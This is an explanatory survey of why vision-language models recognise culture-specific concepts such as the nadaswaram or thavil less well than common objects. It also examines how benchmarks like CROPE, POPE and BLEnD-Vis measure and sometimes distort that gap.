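# Performance gaps of AI models on culture-specific concepts that are rare in training data

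## What culture-specific concepts are and how models learn to recognise them

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models reliably name a cat or a guitar but do much worse on culture-specific concepts, which are kinds of object, dish, garment, practice or event that people meet mainly within a particular community. One example is the thavil, a South Indian drum. A performance gap is the difference in score between two sets of concepts on a given test.

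*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failure with the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. A model may have learned from text that the nadaswaram has a wooden body and a flaring bell, yet be unable to name one in a photograph because it has not linked the instrument's appearance to its name. The model may correctly answer where people play the nadaswaram at weddings, but when asked the same about "this wind instrument" beside a photograph, it cannot retrieve the answer because it does not recognise the instrument. The example is invented, but recorded cases are similar. When *From Local Concepts to Universals* (2024) asked models to mark the bayong, a Philippine bag, in a picture, the models often marked people instead.

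Answering a question about a pictured thing takes two steps, recognising it and recalling a fact about it. For knowledge questions in general, recognition seems to fail more often than recall. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026), a language model classified 76.3% of the wrong answers from four models as cases of mistaking the pictured thing for something else. The share could well differ for instruments and dishes. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) also reports errors that persist after a model has recognised the thing correctly.

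### Concepts, named things and the long tail

A concept has many instances, and learning it means learning what they share. Nadaswarams, for example, come in different makes and appear in different settings, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge is a single object that a model can learn from views of it alone. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on Philippine heritage sites, draws on a similar distinction between recognising a castle and recognising Windsor Castle.

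It also helps to distinguish unfamiliar concepts from unfamiliar-looking examples of familiar ones. People marry nearly everywhere, and a model that fails to recognise an Indian wedding has learned the word "wedding" but applies it too narrowly. With the nadaswaram, the model may not have learned the word at all. The border between the two cases is not sharp, so researchers use rough proxies. For its test set, *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) counted the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page on each concept, and found 267 for "cat" and 11 for "thavil", a drum. This count measures Wikipedia's coverage, and a drum that is commonplace to millions of people can still have only 11 pages.

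"Rare" here means rare in pretraining data, the very large collection of web text and captioned images that models first learn from. A few concepts account for much of this data, while a great many, known as the long tail, appear only a handful of times each. An under-represented culture is one whose concepts seldom appear in such data, however many people belong to it.

### How developers build a model, and where a rare concept gets lost

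Most open models combine three separately trained parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes this method as prevailing.

**The image encoder** turns a picture into lists of numbers, or vectors. The common encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from captioned images on the web. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, set out how SigLIP does this. Take a batch $B$ of images with their captions. Let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector for caption $j$, both scaled to length one. Training minimises

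$$L = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\left(1+\exp\left(z_{ij}\left(-t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b\right)\right)\right)$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it does not, and $t$ and $b$ are two further numbers that training adjusts. The loss falls when an image's vector points the same way as that of its own caption and away from the others. Afterwards the encoder can classify pictures by itself: one feeds it "a photo of a nadaswaram", "a photo of an oboe" and so on, and takes the phrase whose vector lies closest to that of the picture.

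A concept can be missing from the training data for several reasons. There may be no captioned picture of it online, or the caption may be too general. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, noticed that English speakers labelled a koto, a Japanese string instrument, as "instrument". An encoder can't learn the word "koto" from such a caption. The caption may also be in the wrong language. Developers have commonly kept only pairs with English captions, which excludes pictures described in Tamil or Persian. An encoder that Pouget and colleagues trained on English pairs mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada, while one trained on the unfiltered collection identified it correctly.

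**The connector** is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take in. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole arrangement as

$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

Here $\psi$ encodes the image $x$, CONN is the connector, $\phi$ encodes the text $\sigma$, FLAT joins the two into one sequence, and LM is the language model that continues the sequence. Some connectors also reduce the number of image vectors, as in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from 2025, where 576 vectors become 144.

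The connector could lose the detail that separates a nadaswaram from an oboe. To test for such losses, Li and colleagues compared which images lay closest to one another before and after the connector. In the open models LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half of the neighbours changed, and finding pictures of the same bird species became harder. LLaVA's success rate within the first five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbours changed, but its success rate on the bird task rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. A change in neighbours is therefore weak evidence of lost detail on its own, and results for birds may not hold for instruments.

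**The language model** contributes knowledge learned from text. If the word "nadaswaram" rarely appears in that text, the finished model can provide little information about the instrument, even when given a clear image of one. This is often not the main problem for concepts with an English Wikipedia page, since pretraining text usually includes Wikipedia.

**Joint training** then teaches the parts to work together. For its open Qwen3-VL models, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that a model processes). It then trained all the parts together in three stages, on roughly one trillion, one trillion and 100 billion tokens (Qwen, 2025).

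The captions were predominantly Chinese and English, and an older model rewrote them, guided by the original text. An unusual name could be lost in the rewriting, though the Qwen team does not report whether this happened. The team knew about the long tail and made a deliberate trade-off. In its collection of named things, from animals to landmarks to food, it sampled prominent entries more heavily than rare ones so that the rare ones would not dominate the training. It also looked for thinly covered regions of the caption data and added material there.

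Older models were less accurate at naming categories that their joint training covered poorly. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The model's own answers reached at most 47.6% accuracy, while a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's last internal layer reached 77.1%. Some of that difference arose because the classifier was trained on labelled pictures that the model had not been trained on. Still, the last layer evidently retained most of the information needed to tell the categories apart, but the model often could not turn it into the right word. The model named categories correctly more often when they were frequent in its joint training data.

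A vision-language model can score below its own image encoder. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested models from 2024 and earlier on pictures of subjects including flowers, pets and dishes, with five similar-looking options for each picture. Molmo got 68.4% right, while its encoder got 86.7%. Qwen2-VL came within 4.6 points of its encoder, so a large drop is avoidable. In the researchers' own training runs, updating the language model as well as the connector during the first stage raised accuracy by 5.5 points.

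A model can also recognise a concept but fail to recall facts about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with factual questions about pictures, counting only pictures that the model had identified correctly. Eleven did worse than when the question named the thing in words. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19%, against 30% for the language model it was built on, while Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, scored 40% both ways. A language model processes its input through a series of layers, and much of its recall of facts happens in the early ones. In the LLaVA models, the identity of the pictured thing emerged only in later layers, too late for the early layers to use it.

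Not every current model fits this account of separate parts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes a shift towards training on images from the beginning, as in Gemini and Llama 4. This removes some of the joins between the parts, but it doesn't help with concepts that are absent from the training data.

### Parametric and contextual knowledge, zero-shot tests, open models

Parametric knowledge is what a model can use from its weights alone, where weights are the numbers set during training. Contextual knowledge is supplied in the prompt, such as a definition or picture of the nadaswaram. A zero-shot test measures parametric knowledge because it gives the model no worked examples or extra training for the task. A model that fails a zero-shot test might still succeed when given a definition, and *CROPE* tests whether models do.

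An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the training data are public. A closed model can be used only through its owner's service. Most of the evidence on culture-specific concepts comes from open models, because probing a model's internal layers, as Zhang and Venhoff did, requires the weights. Nikandrou and colleagues add in *CROPE* that the behaviour of closed models is hard to explain and often impossible to reproduce. But findings about open models of a few billion parameters may not hold for the strongest systems on the market.

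### Recognition, languages and values

Recognising concepts from many cultures is different from working in many languages or sharing the values of many cultures, though people easily confuse the three. A model that names a nadaswaram in a photograph has recognised the concept, even if it answers in English. A model that answers in fluent Tamil may still call the instrument an oboe. A model can also match Tamil respondents' answers to a survey about family or religion without interpreting any pictures.

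A model's language coverage and its ability to recognise cultural concepts do not always go together. Bagheri Nezhad (2026) reviewed more than fifty papers in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* and concluded that covering many languages is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. Pouget and colleagues tested the distinction more directly by machine-translating the captions of a worldwide image collection into English. An encoder trained on the translated pairs recognised landmarks around the world better than one trained only on pairs originally in English, so it benefited from the images without having to read any other language.

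The performance gap on rare concepts is a gap in recognition, which is a narrow thing to measure. *NormViz* (2026) criticises image tests for mostly covering food, clothing and landmarks and leaving out gestures, behaviour and the norms that govern them. For example, a model could name every garment at a wedding but be unable to identify who should sit where.

### Early studies, 2017 to 2021

Researchers noticed the problem in image classifiers before today's vision-language models existed. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined the geographic origins of the pictures in two widely used training sets. Of the roughly 2 million Open Images pictures whose origin they could determine, more than 32% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%. They then had workers in Hyderabad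 find pictures of bridegrooms from communities the workers identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these grooms "chain mail".

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of household objects from Dollar Street. Photographers for this collection visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's income; a later version covers 63 countries and 38,479 images. Five of the systems were commercial services, tested in their February 2019 versions. The six systems were about 10% less accurate for homes with monthly incomes under $50 than for those with over $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher on pictures from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Part of these gaps may come from the labels, because Dollar Street sometimes files objects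 by what people use them for. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat filed under "bed". A system that correctly answered "mat" would be marked wrong.

Both studies mostly asked about categories that have ordinary English names. For their dataset MaRVL (2021), Liu and colleagues let native speakers choose the categories. Five speakers each of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish proposed things that are common in their culture, and the researchers kept those that more than one person had picked. Native speakers also chose the photographs. Of the 454 concepts selected, 21.1% had no entry in WordNet, the English dictionary database behind ImageNet, and for Tamil the share was 30.2%. The task was to judge whether a sentence about two pictures was true. People scored 96%, while the models of the time did far worse than on a comparable English test.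 Those models are obsolete, but the concepts are still in use. *CROPE* took its starting list from MaRVL and a follow-up dataset. The researchers told the speakers to prefer popular things over heritage and folklore, so MaRVL includes both local concepts, such as a bullfighting festival in Tamil Nadu, and universal ones, such as the handkerchief (*leso* in Swahili).

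## How the gap is measured, and what the measures miss

The measured size of a performance gap depends on the test as well as the model. Test designers decide which concepts to include, who writes the questions, what form the answers take and how to score them. Any of these decisions can widen or narrow the gap.

### Choosing the concepts

Having native speakers nominate concepts, as MaRVL did, keeps out things that only outsiders associate with a culture. But it is slow, and five people can't know everything that is common among speakers of Tamil or Swahili.

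In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2026) compare other sources of concepts for tests. Wikidata, a free database of linked facts, covers a great deal but has gaps for under-represented cultures. Language models can suggest missing concepts, but local experts have to check them because some will be invented or stereotyped. Both sources are limited to what people have already put online. Working directly with communities can find concepts that are not online, and Dev and colleagues expect these to expose critical failures. If they are right, tests drawn from Wikidata probably understate the gap.

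For *CROPE*, Nikandrou and colleagues started with nominated concepts and dropped any that lacked an English Wikipedia page with a picture. For each of five languages, they kept the 40 concepts whose pages existed in the fewest language editions. They also removed concepts that few editions cover but that are common in image-text datasets. Requiring an English page gave them a definition of every concept to put in the prompt, but it excluded the concepts least documented in English, which are probably the hardest for models.

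Few datasets start from a theory of culture. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology, including 320 that contributed datasets. Dataset builders commonly had people write and check questions based on books, websites and image collections, or had language models help draft the material. They relied more on coarse stand-ins for culture than on established social science frameworks.

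### Writing and checking the items

*CROPE* consists of yes/no questions about whether a picture shows a named concept. The difficulty of these questions depends mostly on the wrong answers. A hard negative is a wrong answer chosen because it resembles the right one. To find hard negatives for the thavil, Nikandrou and colleagues looked it up in Wikidata, which lists it as a membranophone, an instrument that makes sound with a stretched skin. They took other membranophones, such as the tambourine, as candidates and used the language model Llama 3 to generate ten more concepts with a similar use, appearance or origin. They then showed the picture to PaliGemma, an open vision-language model, and ranked the candidates by how likely the model was to wrongly accept each one. They sampled up to three per picture.

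Three annotators, all fluent in English and native speakers of the concept's language of origin, checked each item against the Wikipedia summary and picture. The researchers discarded items on which two annotators were unsure or the three reached no consensus, which left 1,060 items. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Discarding disputed items makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the cases where people within a community disagree about what counts as an example of the concept.

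Using a model to pick the negatives makes the results depend on that model. PaliGemma was also one of the models tested, and the selection probably lowered its score. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) raises a similar concern about SimpleQA, a text-only test that OpenAI released in 2024. Its makers chose questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them. A test built this way can still rank models, but its scores don't reliably show how often a model fails on ordinary pictures.

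In other tests, models write or rephrase the questions. GPT-4o wrote the knowledge questions for *CultureVLM* (2025), under instructions not to name the pictured concept. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to select 313 question templates whose answers a picture could show, and then to rephrase them. Human annotators flagged 39 of the 313 for correction. Errors that checkers miss matter more for a measured gap than for an average score, because they may cluster in the regions the checkers know least about.

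### The form of the answer

A model that guesses gets half of all yes/no questions right and a quarter of those with four options. The options can also act as hints. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test on African cultures, therefore uses both multiple-choice and open questions. Open questions are closer to how people use these models, but grading them means deciding whether "a kind of oboe" is an acceptable answer for a nadaswaram. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), which introduced the open-answer test CulturalVQA, uses a language model to make that decision.

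Some tests have the model locate the object, as *From Local Concepts to Universals* did with the bayong. Researchers usually score the marked area $P$ against the true area $T$ by their overlap,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}$$

and count the answer as correct above some threshold, often 0.5. A model can fail here because it is bad at drawing boxes, even if it knows what a bayong is.

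The measured gap can nearly double depending on the form of the question. Tan and colleagues asked about the same everyday facts in three ways. The first question names a region and asks, for example, which food people eat there. The second names the food and asks for the region. The third replaces the food's name with a picture and the words "this food". Averaged over twelve models from 2024 and 2025, the difference between the best and worst of 16 regions was 22 points for the first form, 42 for the second and 29 for the third. One possible reason for the larger gap in the second form is that its answer options are regions, so a model that picks "US" whenever it is unsure will do well on the American questions.

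### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. With $n$ questions, correct answers $y_i$ and model answers $\hat y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 if not. Accuracy misleads when one answer is more common than the others. The correct answer to 64.7% of the *CROPE* questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 64.7%.

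The F1 score penalises this. For a given answer, such as "yes", precision $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of true "yes" items that the model finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Nikandrou and colleagues appear to average the F1 for "yes" with the F1 for "no". On that measure, the model that always answers "no" gets 79% for "no" and zero for "yes", or about 39% overall. (The paper prints 39.22 for this baseline under recall and 32.26 under F1, apparently because the columns in that row are out of order.)

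Consistency is stricter. The researchers ask several questions about each picture, some with the answer "yes" and some with "no", and the model earns a point only if it gets all of them right. For $m$ pictures, with $Q_j$ the set of questions about picture $j$,

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\prod_{i\in Q_j}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

On *CROPE*, a model that gives the same answer every time scores zero for consistency. LLaVA-1.5 (2023) had an F1 of 62.3% but a consistency of 38.4%.

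Consistency, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every form, cannot exceed the model's lowest accuracy on any one form. In *BLEnD-Vis*, GPT-4o (2024) answered 63.4% of the rephrased text questions correctly, 92.0% of the matching picture questions, and 60.8% in both forms. The highest possible consistency was therefore 63.4%, and GPT-4o also got the picture version right for almost every question it answered correctly in text. Tan and colleagues nevertheless take the 60.8% as a sign of fragility across text and images.

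To compare regions, let $a_r$ be a model's accuracy in region $r$. Three summaries are common:

$$\text{range}=\max_r a_r-\min_r a_r,\qquad \text{worst-region score}=\min_r a_r,\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{\min_r a_r}{\max_r a_r}$$

They can disagree about which model is better. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Region 1 | Region 2 | Mean | Range | Worst-region score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
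| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 60 | 0.67 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 62.5 | 15 | 55 | 0.79 |

Model B has half model A's range and a better ratio, but people in both regions get more correct answers from model A. A developer could shrink A's gap by making it worse in region 1. The range is still informative because A makes four times as many errors in region 2 as in region 1, while B makes only one and a half times as many. But it should be reported next to the regional scores, and anyone choosing a model for region 2 should look at the worst-region score first.

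The ratio also depends on how easy it is to guess the answer. If these questions had four options, guessing would give 25% accuracy, and correcting for it with $(a_r-0.25)/0.75$ would lower the ratios to 0.54 for A and 0.67 for B.

The range also grows with the number of regions, even when a model's true accuracy is the same in all of them. CVQA, a multiple-choice test by Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024), has about 10,000 questions covering 30 countries. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts 39 country-language pairs in it, or roughly 256 questions per pair. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on every pair, each measured score would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/256}$, or about 3 points, and the best and worst of the 39 scores would typically differ by about 13 points by chance.

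### Countries as cultures

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks and identifies six recurring flaws. These include treating countries as cultures, letting a few annotators stand for a whole group, and assuming consensus where people disagree. SeaExam, for instance, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. AlKhamissi and colleagues limit their argument to text and write that image tests need a different framework.

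The objection about countries also applies to image tests, which report scores by country too. A national average can hide a gap within the country. *BLEnD-Vis* scores West Java separately from Indonesia as a whole, and the twelve models averaged 49% on West Java and 62% on Indonesia. Finer divisions partly address this. CVQA, for example, uses several languages each for India and Indonesia. AlKhamissi and colleagues still accept the nation as one layer among several.

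Testing individual concepts avoids part of the problem, since a thavil is the same instrument wherever it is photographed. But people must still choose and check the concepts, and Nikandrou and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting annotators by native language may overlook minorities.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) makes a deeper objection, that culture is a process people take part in rather than a collection of facts. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to call a score on naming instruments "cultural understanding". The score is still useful, because someone who photographs a nadaswaram and asks what it is needs the right name. The paper suggests describing much of this work as localization, meaning fitting a system to the place where people use it.

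### A narrow range of facts

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions, of which 128 concern Colombia. Zahra and colleagues found that 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded, and traced them to a single contributor. A good score on the Colombian questions would therefore mostly reflect recall of founding dates. Counting by country, 362 questions (8.4%) refer to the Global South, but only 234 (5.4%) remain without the Colombian ones.

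Zahra and colleagues also graded every question on a six-part rubric for cultural responsiveness. These grades are weaker evidence than the Colombian count, which doesn't depend on the rubric. On two of the six parts, the human raters agreed less than chance would predict, even after discussing their differences.

An image test could have the same fault as the text-only SimpleQA, for example if one contributor supplied all the photographs for a country and most of them showed soup. In *BLEnD-Vis*, 31% of the questions are about food and 21% are about sport. *CROPE* has at most 40 concepts per language, with about five questions each, so one badly chosen concept can move a language's accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Researchers can check for these problems by reporting the number of distinct concepts and contributors per region and recalculating the scores without the largest contributor.

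### Several correct answers

In a multiple-choice test, an option marked wrong can be correct, because people in several regions may eat the same dish and an instrument may have more than one name or spelling. Tan and colleagues removed questions in which more than one of the regions offered was a valid answer. But if their data are incomplete, a region where people eat the dish but nobody mentioned it would still count as wrong.

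Zahra and colleagues object to SimpleQA's rule that every question must have a single indisputable answer. The rule favours facts that can be checked in written archives over contested or orally transmitted histories. This objection applies more to questions about what a ritual means than to naming a drum from a photograph, because people who know the drum will mostly agree on its name. For open-ended questions, test builders can accept any name on a list agreed with native speakers.

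### One score for two abilities

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) audited NormAd-ETI, a text-only test of etiquette with 2,615 short stories from 75 countries. The model judges whether a character's behaviour is acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither". Depending on the version, it sees a specific rule, a country with an abstract value, or only a country. Seven models averaged 78% accuracy with the rule and 55% with only the country. One possible explanation for this gap is that the models know little about the countries' customs.

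The audit points to another cause. "Neither" is the correct answer when a story is paired with an unrelated rule. In one item, the story is about greeting a host and thanking her, and the rule is about dressing neatly. A model can't notice this mismatch when it sees only the country, because the prompt leaves out the rule that makes "neither" correct. The models identified 47% of the "neither" items when they saw the rule and 5% when they saw only the country.

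Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour conformed to it. They scored both answers with Youden's $J$, the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus one, which is zero for guessing. Between the two conditions, the score for whether the rule applied fell from 0.63 to 0.05, while the score for conformity fell only from 0.88 to 0.53. Asking separately worked well for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but five small open models still confused the two questions. They tended to say that a rule did not apply when it did apply and the behaviour broke it.

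The audit covers one benchmark, and its particular fault has no direct counterpart in a test of naming objects, but the general problem does. A model that wrongly answers where people play "this wind instrument" could have failed to recognise the instrument or to recall where it is played. *CultureVLM* has separate questions for recognition, knowledge and reasoning about a scene. But its knowledge questions don't name the concept, so a model that can't recognise it will usually fail those too. Separating the two failures requires asking the same question twice, once with the concept's name and once with its picture.

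### Unequal difficulty and unequal pictures

A lower score for one region may mean that its questions were harder. The choice of negatives alone can make them harder, since it is harder to tell a thavil from another drum than from a cow. Nikandrou and colleagues therefore made an easy version of *CROPE* in which the negatives come from a different category. Comparing the two versions helps show how much of a low score is due to lookalikes. The gap between two sets of concepts is easier to interpret when their negatives are similarly difficult.

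A model may also do worse on one region for reasons unrelated to culture, such as photographs that are darker, smaller or more cluttered. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating the pictures. *BLEnD-Vis* used a Google image generator to produce 4,916 pictures. In a comparison with real photographs, the models' performance differed by only 1.7%. Annotators checked a sample of about 500 pictures for plausibility, using search engines to look up concepts they didn't know.

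However, an image generator trained on few examples of a concept may draw it wrongly, and checking a sample of one in ten pictures will miss many of these errors. The generator was also given the region that each *BLEnD-Vis* picture was meant to represent, so it may have added hints to the background, such as typical buildings or clothes. Such hints might partly explain why the models scored so much higher with pictures (70% on average) than with the same questions in text (52%).

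### Text shortcuts

A model may answer a question about an image without using the image. The usual check, which *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recommends, is to run the test again with the image withheld. The difference between the two scores shows how much the image contributed. *MMGist* (2026) audited 18 general benchmarks, mostly in English, and found that weak dependence on the image was pervasive.

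The results on CulturalVQA are more reassuring, because text shortcuts can't account for most of GPT-4V's score. CulturalVQA tested a language model on the question alone, the question with the country, and the question with the names of things that Google Lens had found in the picture. The model did best with the Google Lens names, but it still scored far below GPT-4V, which saw the picture.

Questions that a model can answer by guessing might distort comparisons between regions. A language model guesses better about cultures it has read a lot about, so these questions will tend to favour those cultures and exaggerate the gap in recognition. Country names in the question are a particular risk. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested which values models attribute to people in pictures, then replaced the pictures with written descriptions. For Qwen2.5-VL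 (2025), the correlation that measured how well its answers reflected religion fell from 0.41 to 0.04. For nationality, the models sometimes did better without the picture.

Using several models to find faulty questions also has limits. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. If the models all call the nadaswaram an oboe, their agreement is no reason to change the answer key.

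### AI models as judges

Open answers are expensive to mark by hand, so researchers often have another model do it. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice on questions of taste. The researchers generated 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese, in matched pairs such as a celebratory meal from each country. Five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China answered a question about each picture on a five-point scale. The researchers were looking for disagreements like the one over convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China see as fresh and reliable.

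Ratings were consistent within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12, and their average ratings of a picture differed by 1.77 points. The groups readily agreed on which pictures were American and which were Chinese, so they disagreed about how to evaluate the pictures rather than which culture they belonged to.

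Six models then rated the same pictures: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. On average, their ratings were 1.03 points away from the Chinese group's and 1.37 from the American group's. Nearly all of this difference came from the Chinese pictures, where the distances were 0.94 and 1.83. The Americans gave many of these pictures low ratings, but the models seldom gave a 1 or a 2, so their ratings looked like agreement with the Chinese annotators. Instructing the models to answer as an American reduced the difference but didn't remove it, and showing them rated examples slightly increased it. The developer's home country had little effect.

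These numbers don't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because Lee and colleagues deliberately included pictures that would split the groups and had only ten annotators, all of them familiar with both cultures. With 30 pairs of real photographs, the pattern was the same but weaker. The direction of the lean also depends on which pictures they chose. But in general, "agreement with humans" is incomplete unless one knows which humans, and Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. *CuBEs* (2026), which tests AI judges on conversations, reports agreement separately for each of 12 cultures, with at least five annotators from each.

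The *Jury Duty* finding does little to undermine measurements of the recognition gap. Whether "nagaswaram" is an acceptable spelling of "nadaswaram" is a question of fact, and the paper gives no reason to distrust an AI judge on it. The finding matters more for tests that score whether a description is respectful or a generated picture is appealing.

### Combining the measures

Dev and colleagues propose a framework that would combine many such tests. They divide cultural intelligence into three capabilities. Sensing is noticing whether culture matters to a request, as it does for a question about breakfast but not for one about the boiling point of water. Scoping is working out which culture the request concerns. Fluency is giving a good answer, which requires accurate knowledge, an awareness of variety within a culture, and an appropriate manner. Researchers would measure each capability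 with several indicators, some with answers that can be looked up and others that depend on human judgement. Recognising a thavil falls under accurate knowledge, so it covers only a small part of the framework.

The framework doesn't include scores for any model. Dev and colleagues warn that people may mistake a high score for a guarantee that a system is safe or suitable. They also argue that a single number often can't capture so many abilities, and that developers should weight the indicators according to a product's purpose. For a product launching in only one country, for example, global diversity may matter less. This is sensible, but the developer's choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. With enough weight on equality between regions, model B in the table above would score higher than model A.

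## A controlled comparison of common and culture-specific concepts

*CROPE* comes closest to a direct test of whether models recognise culture-specific concepts less well than common ones, because Nikandrou and colleagues asked the same models the same kind of yes/no question about both. In one item, models see a noken, a knotted bag from Papua that people hang from the head, and must say whether the image contains a noken. In another, they see ugali, an East African maize porridge, and must say whether the image contains injera, an Ethiopian flatbread. The 1,060 items cover 158 pictured concepts across Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish, ranging from 24 for Tamil to 39 for Swahili.

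The researchers used the number of Wikipedia editions covering a concept as a measure of its rarity. To check this measure, they tested how well PaliGemma predicted the captions of Wikipedia pictures, and it did better on concepts with pages in more languages. Most of the wrong names PaliGemma helped select are close lookalikes, but a few are odd. In one item, the question is whether a picture of a parai, a Tamil drum, is about oompah, the sound of a brass band.

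To check the answers, native speakers first had to get at least seven of ten trial items right. They were told to try not to rely on outside knowledge, so the answer key follows Wikipedia's definition of a noken, even though a Papuan might dispute it.

For common objects, Nikandrou and colleagues used POPE, a test that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to measure how often models report objects that are not there. POPE has six questions about each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection labelled by people for 80 types of everyday object. Three questions name objects in the photograph and three name absent ones. Nikandrou and colleagues used the adversarial version, in which the absent objects usually appear alongside those in the picture, such as a keyboard where there is a computer mouse.

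### The drop from POPE to *CROPE*

The main comparison covers 14 open models with up to 11 billion parameters and three closed ones. All date from 2024 except LLaVA-1.5 (2023). The scores below are zero-shot averages over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | POPE F1 | *CROPE* F1 | "Yes" answers on *CROPE* | *CROPE* consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 82.2 | 62.3 | 60.6% | 38.4 |
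| Molmo 7B | 83.9 | 62.5 | 66.7% | 43.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 87.7 | 70.7 | 60.8% | 53.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.9 | 74.1 | 58.2% | 58.5 |
| VILA 8B | 82.3 | 74.9 | 28.2% | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 85.1 | 79.1 | 43.0% | 64.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 88.5 | 79.3 | 30.0% | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 88.7 | 88.9 | 37.6% | 82.5 |

Every open model in the main comparison scored 6 to 21 points lower on *CROPE*, with an average drop of 15. The two Gemini models dropped by about 9 points. GPT-4o scored the same on both tests.

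The correct answer is "yes" for 35.3% of the items, but 12 of the 14 open models answered "yes" more often than that. The published averages imply that LLaVA-1.5 accepted about 83% of the correct names and 48% of the incorrect ones, while GPT-4o accepted about 88% and 10%. Nearly all the difference between the two was therefore in how often they accepted the names of lookalikes. LLaVA-1.5's "yes" answers were right only about half the time. VILA answered "yes" too rarely, accepting about 59% of the correct names and 11% of the incorrect ones.

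Models have also said "yes" too often about common concepts. Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA (2023) answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial POPE questions, which concern ordinary objects such as chairs. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33 on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.2, so it had evidently learned to say "no" about common objects, but it still often said "yes" to a lookalike of a rare one.

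Models with similar F1 scores can differ in consistency, the percentage of pictures for which a model answers every question correctly. Llama-3.2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both have an F1 of about 79, but Llama-3.2's consistency is 65% and Gemini's is only 50%. Gemini's low rate of "yes" answers probably explains the gap. The correct answer to most questions is "no", so answering "no" too often does little to lower the score on individual questions, but a single missed "yes" means the whole picture is counted as wrong.

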